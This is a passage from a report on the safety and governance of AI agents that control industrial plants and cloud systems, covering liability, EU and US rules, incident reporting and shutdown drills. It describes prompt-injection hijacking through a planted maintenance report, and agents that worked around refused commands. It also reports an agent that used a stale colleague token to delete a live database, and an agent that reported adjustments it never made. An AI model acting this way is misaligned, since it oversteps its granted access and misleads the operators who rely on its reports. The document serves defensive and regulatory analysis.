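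Owners can look for such cases by matching every change in a controller's configuration with a work order, which the Siemens advisory recommends for finding intruders. A change without a work order could come from an attacker, a careless engineer or the owner's agent. Giving agents separate accounts would make it much easier to identify the source.

### Applying the attack results to an owner's agent

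An outsider could hijack the water utility's agent by hiding instructions in a maintenance report that it reads. If the agent can already send setpoints to SCADA, the hijacker doesn't need 16 minutes to cross the network. A password like the one that stopped the Monterrey attacker wouldn't help, because the agent already has access. But if the agent can only read data exported from the plant, the hijacker still has to break in, and the attack tests are more relevant.

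Those tests don't measure how often such a hijacking would succeed, because Booz Allen's staff asked their models to attack and AISI switched off its models' safeguards. In a hijacking, text planted in a maintenance report would first have to make an agent abandon the job its owner gave it. The pipeline and log experiments are a better guide to that step, and their success rates varied greatly with the model and where the text appeared.

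The tests are even less informative about how often agents make mistakes. An agent can mistakenly overfill the tank with one permitted command, without discovering a flaw or stealing a password. An older model that would fail every AISI range could do that just as easily, so skill at hacking is a poor measure of how dangerous an agent is as a plant operator.

Some of the test findings also apply to ordinary use. When a controller or firewall blocked the models in Booz Allen's test, they often tried something else. They had instructions to attack, but agents doing ordinary work in cloud accounts have also worked around refusals. A plant owner should not assume that an agent will stop when a command is rejected. A fixed limit on retries, followed by a call to an operator, would be safer.

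If the utility connects its agent to a gateway with 14 devices so that it can fill one tank, a hijacker may gain control of all 14, and an agent that confuses two names may command the wrong device. The utility can reduce this risk by giving the agent a connection that accepts only the inflow setpoint for that tank, but staff then have to add each new task by hand.

False information can cost a factory money even when no machine is damaged. An article in Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical factory that discovers an intruder in its production system after finishing a shipment. The parts may be perfect, but the customer may refuse them if nobody can trust the recorded temperatures and pressures. A factory's own agent could cause the same problem by reporting adjustments it never made, as the agent in the climate-chamber experiment did. The article recommends independent measurements of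 production, which would let the factory check both its machines and the agent's reports.

The local setting that blocked the remote motor start in Booz Allen's laboratory is useful against attackers, hijacked agents and mistaken agents because it doesn't depend on who sent the command. The drawback is that someone has to walk to the motor to start it. That would be impractical for a pump that runs every hour, but it is probably worthwhile for a machine that people regularly climb inside to clean.

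## Who is responsible, and which rules apply

At least four parties decide on safeguards for an AI agent, such as a local switch on a motor: the developer of the model, the maker of the software that runs it, the provider of the cloud service or industrial equipment, and the organisation that grants the agent access. One company can hold several of these roles, as Amazon did in the Kiro interruption, which it attributed to misconfigured access controls.

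### What each party controlled

Suppose the theatre ticket company's agent can't restart the staging server, tries a colleague's old token and deletes the live database. Suppose also that the water utility's agent raises a tank's inflow to 0.10 m³ a second and the tank overflows.

| Party | Its decisions about the ticket database | Its decisions about the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How firmly to train the model to stop at a credential error | How thoroughly to test whether the model considers the water level before requesting an inflow |
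| Maker of the agent software | Whether the agent can read files outside its task and delete data without asking | Whether the approval screen shows the predicted level |
| Cloud or equipment provider | Whether to offer narrower tokens and delay deletions | Whether the controller checks who sent a command |
| Organisation that grants access | Whether to leave the token on the machine; where to keep backups | Whether the agent may change setpoints; whether to fit a separate level switch |

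Several of these parties could each have prevented the loss on their own. The ticket company could have removed the token, and the cloud provider could have kept the data for 48 hours. So showing that one party made a mistake doesn't clear the others.

Responsibility is harder to trace when agents pass work to one another. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, several agents plan, look up and carry out a payment, and the result is wrong. Investigators struggle to establish which component or design choice caused the error, because each agent had a narrow task and the logs are fragmented. The Directorate advises organisations to state in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risks.

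### Those who grant permissions and those who sell the tools

The organisation that grants an agent access usually knows most about the consequences. A ticket company knows which database holds live orders, and a utility knows what stands beside its tank. These organisations also benefit from the agent's work and can refuse to use it. If sellers of agents paid for every loss, customers would have less reason to protect their credentials, and sellers might remove useful features to protect themselves.

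But customers can't easily guard against a hidden danger in a product, such as the wide scope of PocketOS's domain token. Sellers also learn from accidents across thousands of customers, while each customer sees only its own.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, which can also be a reason to hold the seller responsible. As an invented example, suppose a cloud provider has 10,000 customers, and each needs two hours to find and replace its old tokens. That is 20,000 hours of work, and some customers will still miss a token. If the provider could delay every deletion by 48 hours with 500 hours of programming, it could prevent most of the permanent losses for a fortieth of the effort.

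The two arguments are strongest for different decisions. Delayed deletion suits nearly every customer and requires no knowledge of their business, so it is reasonable to expect the seller to provide it by default. Whether an agent may change the inflow of a particular tank depends on local facts, so the utility should be responsible for that decision. A customer who knowingly turns off a safe default takes on most of the responsibility. Responsibility is harder to assign when a safer default would break existing customers' work. For example, if Railway had delayed deletions, it might have broken engineers' scripts that relied on immediate deletion.

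When businesses deal with each other, who pays for a loss depends largely on their contract, and sellers' standard terms often cap what a customer can recover. The EU's revised product liability rules treat software as a product from 9 December 2026, but only individuals can claim under them. The rules cover losses such as injury, damage to private property and destruction of private data, so the ticket company couldn't use them to claim compensation for its database.

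### Which rules bind and which advise

As of late 2026, none of the documents in this table that deal mainly with agents is binding.

| Rule or document | Whom it covers | Date | Binding? | Mentions agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and users of AI systems in the EU | In force since August 2024; main high-risk duties start in December 2027 | Yes | In a list of codes for certification bodies |
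| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, water and cloud services | National laws due by October 2024 | Yes, through national law | No |
| US electricity reliability standards (CIP) | Owners and operators of the bulk power system | Latest version of one standard took effect in April 2026 | Yes | No |
| IEC 62443 | Industrial plant owners, contractors and equipment makers | Published in parts since 2009 | Only if a law or contract requires it | No; the main parts predate them |
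| IEC 61508 | Makers and users of electronic safety systems | Second edition, 2010 | Only if a law or contract requires it | No |
| NIST's agent standards initiative | Developers and users of agents | February 2026 | No | Yes |
| OWASP's list of agent risks | Builders and defenders of agents | December 2025 | No | Yes |
| Agent guidance from CISA and its partners | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | May 2026 | No | Yes |

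A binding rule can apply to an AI agent without mentioning agents. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, requires measures such as access control, backups and supply-chain security, and it makes managers responsible for approving them. If a water utility leaves an administrator's token where an agent can read it, the utility has an access-control problem under NIS2, just as it would if a contractor could read the token.

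### Safety components under the EU AI Act

The AI Act reserves its heaviest duties, such as risk management, logging and human oversight, for high-risk systems. These include AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, which the law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists as critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July amendment to the Act, changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for purposes unrelated to safety, such as optimising performance or automating routine work, doesn't qualify. A system sold as an efficiency tool still qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety.

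An agent that fills a water tank at night to save electricity might therefore fall outside the high-risk category if the worst result is a spill of clean water, but an agent that sets the chlorine dose probably wouldn't. The definition doesn't specify whether other safeguards count, such as a separate valve that would close before anyone was harmed. An agent that repairs a ticket company's servers almost certainly falls outside the category because ticket sales aren't critical infrastructure.

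The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) help with such cases, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the draft makes clear that involving a person doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category. A utility couldn't avoid the rules just by having an operator approve each chlorine dose.

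These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Systems already in use by the relevant deadline are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Agent suppliers often replace their models, and it isn't clear whether a new model would count as a significant change.

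The amendment moves the detailed requirements for AI in machinery, such as robotic arms, into the EU's separate machinery rules. The Commission must write those requirements in time for them to apply by 2 August 2028.

Under the Act, if the utility connects a general-purpose agent to its chlorine equipment and so turns it into a high-risk system, the utility legally becomes the system's provider, with a provider's duties. The original seller must then supply documentation, explain known failure modes and give technical access for testing. The amendment adds fines for sellers that don't cooperate. But the seller is exempt if it has clearly specified, for example in the terms of sale, that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. The utility could then have to meet its duties without the seller's help.

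The amendment mentions "Agentic AI" in its list of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems. The code helps determine which bodies may assess an agent, but it places no extra duty on the agent's maker.

### Electricity and industrial safety standards

In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which become mandatory once federal regulators approve them. A commentator on Energy Central points out that almost all of these standards predate generative AI and neither permit nor forbid it. A utility must still control access and changes to the systems the standards cover, including when an agent makes the change.

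The security management standard CIP-003-9 took effect on 1 April 2026, according to ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026). It adds controls on vendors' remote access to lower-impact systems, and a supplier's agent would likely connect through that access. In March, regulators also approved 11 updated standards that let utilities use virtual machines more widely, according to the Federal Register (2026).

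The rules' limited coverage is a larger gap than their lack of references to AI. NERC (2026) found that most of the operational technology used for generation, transmission and balancing is now outside the medium- and high-impact categories, which have the strictest rules. Far fewer requirements may therefore apply to an agent at a small solar farm than to one in a major control centre, even though the grid depends on many small sites together.

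IEC 62443 has separate parts for plant owners, equipment makers and the contractors who connect systems. Owners can use this division to assign duties around an agent, although someone still has to decide who is responsible for the model.

An agent could invalidate a safety rating under IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems, without touching any safety equipment. Engineers rate a safety function by how often it fails when needed if the process needs it no more than once a year, and by dangerous failures per hour if the process needs it more often. If a careless agent makes the utility's tank need its level switch every month instead of every two years, the old rating no longer applies and engineers have to reassess the switch. The 2010 edition also advises against using AI to correct faults in software at the top three of its four safety levels.

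### The advisory documents on agents

NIST's initiative is at an early stage. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists its three aims: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research into agent security and identity. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) encouraged financial institutions to comment early, before the resulting standards influence purchasing requirements and supervisors' decisions. A voluntary standard can become compulsory in practice if a large customer or a regulator asks for it.

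OWASP drew on more than 100 contributors for its list of agent risks. Many of the companies that praised the list at its release sell security products, so their praise is weak evidence that it works. The list is most useful as a checklist of what could go wrong. Following it doesn't prove that an organisation has met any legal duty.

The agent guidance that CISA (2026) and its partners issued on 1 May is more restrictive. It recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access, especially to critical systems. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals similar advice in August and recommended that a person review and approve agents' actions. Giving an agent an administrator's token for a live database goes against this guidance but isn't illegal in itself. Going against the December 2025 guidance on AI in industrial systems isn't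 illegal in itself either.

### Who has to report an agent-caused outage

Reporting duties depend on the kind of organisation and the harm, and some rules cover only incidents that look like attacks.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Does an honest mistake count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | The affected organisation | The national cyber-response team or authority | First warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 hours, final report a month after that | Yes, if the disruption is significant |
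| EU data protection law (GDPR) | The organisation responsible for the personal data | The data protection authority | 72 hours | Yes, unless the loss is unlikely to put people at risk |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | The national market surveillance authority | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, usually 15 otherwise | Yes, if the harm is serious |
| AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models | The model developer | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | Yes, if the harm is serious |
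| US electricity standard CIP-008 | The grid owner or operator | The industry's information-sharing centre and CISA | One hour after identifying a reportable incident | Only if the event looks suspicious |

The AI Act's duty to report accidents involving high-risk systems has little practical effect yet, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The July amendment doesn't list the reporting duty itself among the postponed provisions. Model developers have a separate reporting duty, which Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* describes and which began in August 2025. So at the end of 2026, the developer of the model may have an AI-specific duty to report an accident while the company that sold the agent has none.

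Even when the high-risk duty applies, it will cover a disruption to critical infrastructure only if the disruption is both serious and irreversible. An outage that staff fully repair from a backup might therefore not qualify. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's (2025) summary of the European Commission's (2025) draft reporting guidance, a disruption is serious if it creates an imminent threat. Providers that already report under equivalent EU laws will mostly be exempt from reporting the same event again.

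Both of the hypothetical accidents could go unreported. Ticket sales fall outside NIS2, so the ticket company would probably need to consider only data protection law. It could decide that losing a list of seat bookings puts nobody at risk. NIS2 does cover the utility's sector, but spilling 800 litres of water is unlikely to be a significant disruption.

### What incident databases can count

Public databases fill some of this gap. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that groups news articles about AI incidents. AI writes the summaries and the reasons for classifying each case, and every entry carries a notice that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views.

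The OECD's entry on Kiro, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool*, lists at least two outages, but Amazon denies that the second affected AWS. The entry also classifies the interruption as harm to critical infrastructure, although Amazon says the problem affected one cost-tracking tool in one region. The event is very unlikely to meet the AI Act's test of serious and irreversible disruption, so the OECD's incident counts wouldn't be comparable with counts under the Act.

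The OECD's entry on PocketOS, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, lists real estate among the affected industries, although the company serves car rental firms. It also reports that the agent deleted all the backups, but Railway still held copies at another site. These errors would distort counts of accidents by industry or by permanent data loss.

Such a monitor can help researchers find cases and track changes in press attention. Like Cyera's count, it can't include unpublished accidents or give an accident rate. It also misses weaknesses that vendors fix without a public advisory. A more useful record would identify the credential, who granted it, whether anyone approved the action, and which control failed or was missing. Only the organisations involved have most of that information.

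### Controls on paper and evidence that they work

An organisation can collect that information itself, starting with four written controls.

| Control | What the organisation writes down | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A named person who answers for each agent, and a deputy | When called without notice, the owner can explain what the agent can delete and how to stop it |
| Permission register | Each agent's credentials, with their purpose, limits and expiry dates | A search of the agent's machine finds no unlisted credential |
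| Change authority | Who may widen an agent's permissions or approve a production change | The agent's attempt to widen its own permissions fails; each logged change matches an approval |
| Tested shutdown | Who may stop the agent, how, and what takes over its work | Staff complete a timed drill on the working system |

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends regularly comparing the register with the agents actually running, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't listed. At the ticket company, the register would list one token for the staging agent, but a search of the machine would find two. Someone would then have to remove the old token or justify keeping it. If staff only check the register against the permissions they meant to grant, they will miss tokens like the one that caused the deletion.

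The Directorate also advises that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. The organisation can check logs to see whether people follow that rule. If the provider's log contains 240 production changes in a month and 228 match an approval, the other 12 need an explanation. Even if every change matches an approval, reviewers may not have read the requests carefully, so the organisation could occasionally insert a harmless test request that they should refuse.

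The owner responsible for an agent also needs the authority to stop it. OpenAI's staff noticed its agents' message board two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, but the on-call team let the run continue. A written rule should specify who may stop an agent without asking anyone else, including at night.

A drill should measure the time from the first warning until the service rejects the agent's commands. Staff should revoke the agent's credential as well as close its program, because the agent may have started other agents or a copy of its token may still work. Suppose the utility's operators need 20 seconds to notice a warning and 40 seconds to revoke access, but the tank overflows after 50 seconds. The utility then can't rely on shutdown to prevent a spill, even if staff carry out the drill perfectly.

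The drill should also test what happens after the agent stops. If the controller keeps the agent's last setpoint, the tank will continue to fill. The utility passes only if the inflow returns to a safe rate without the agent.
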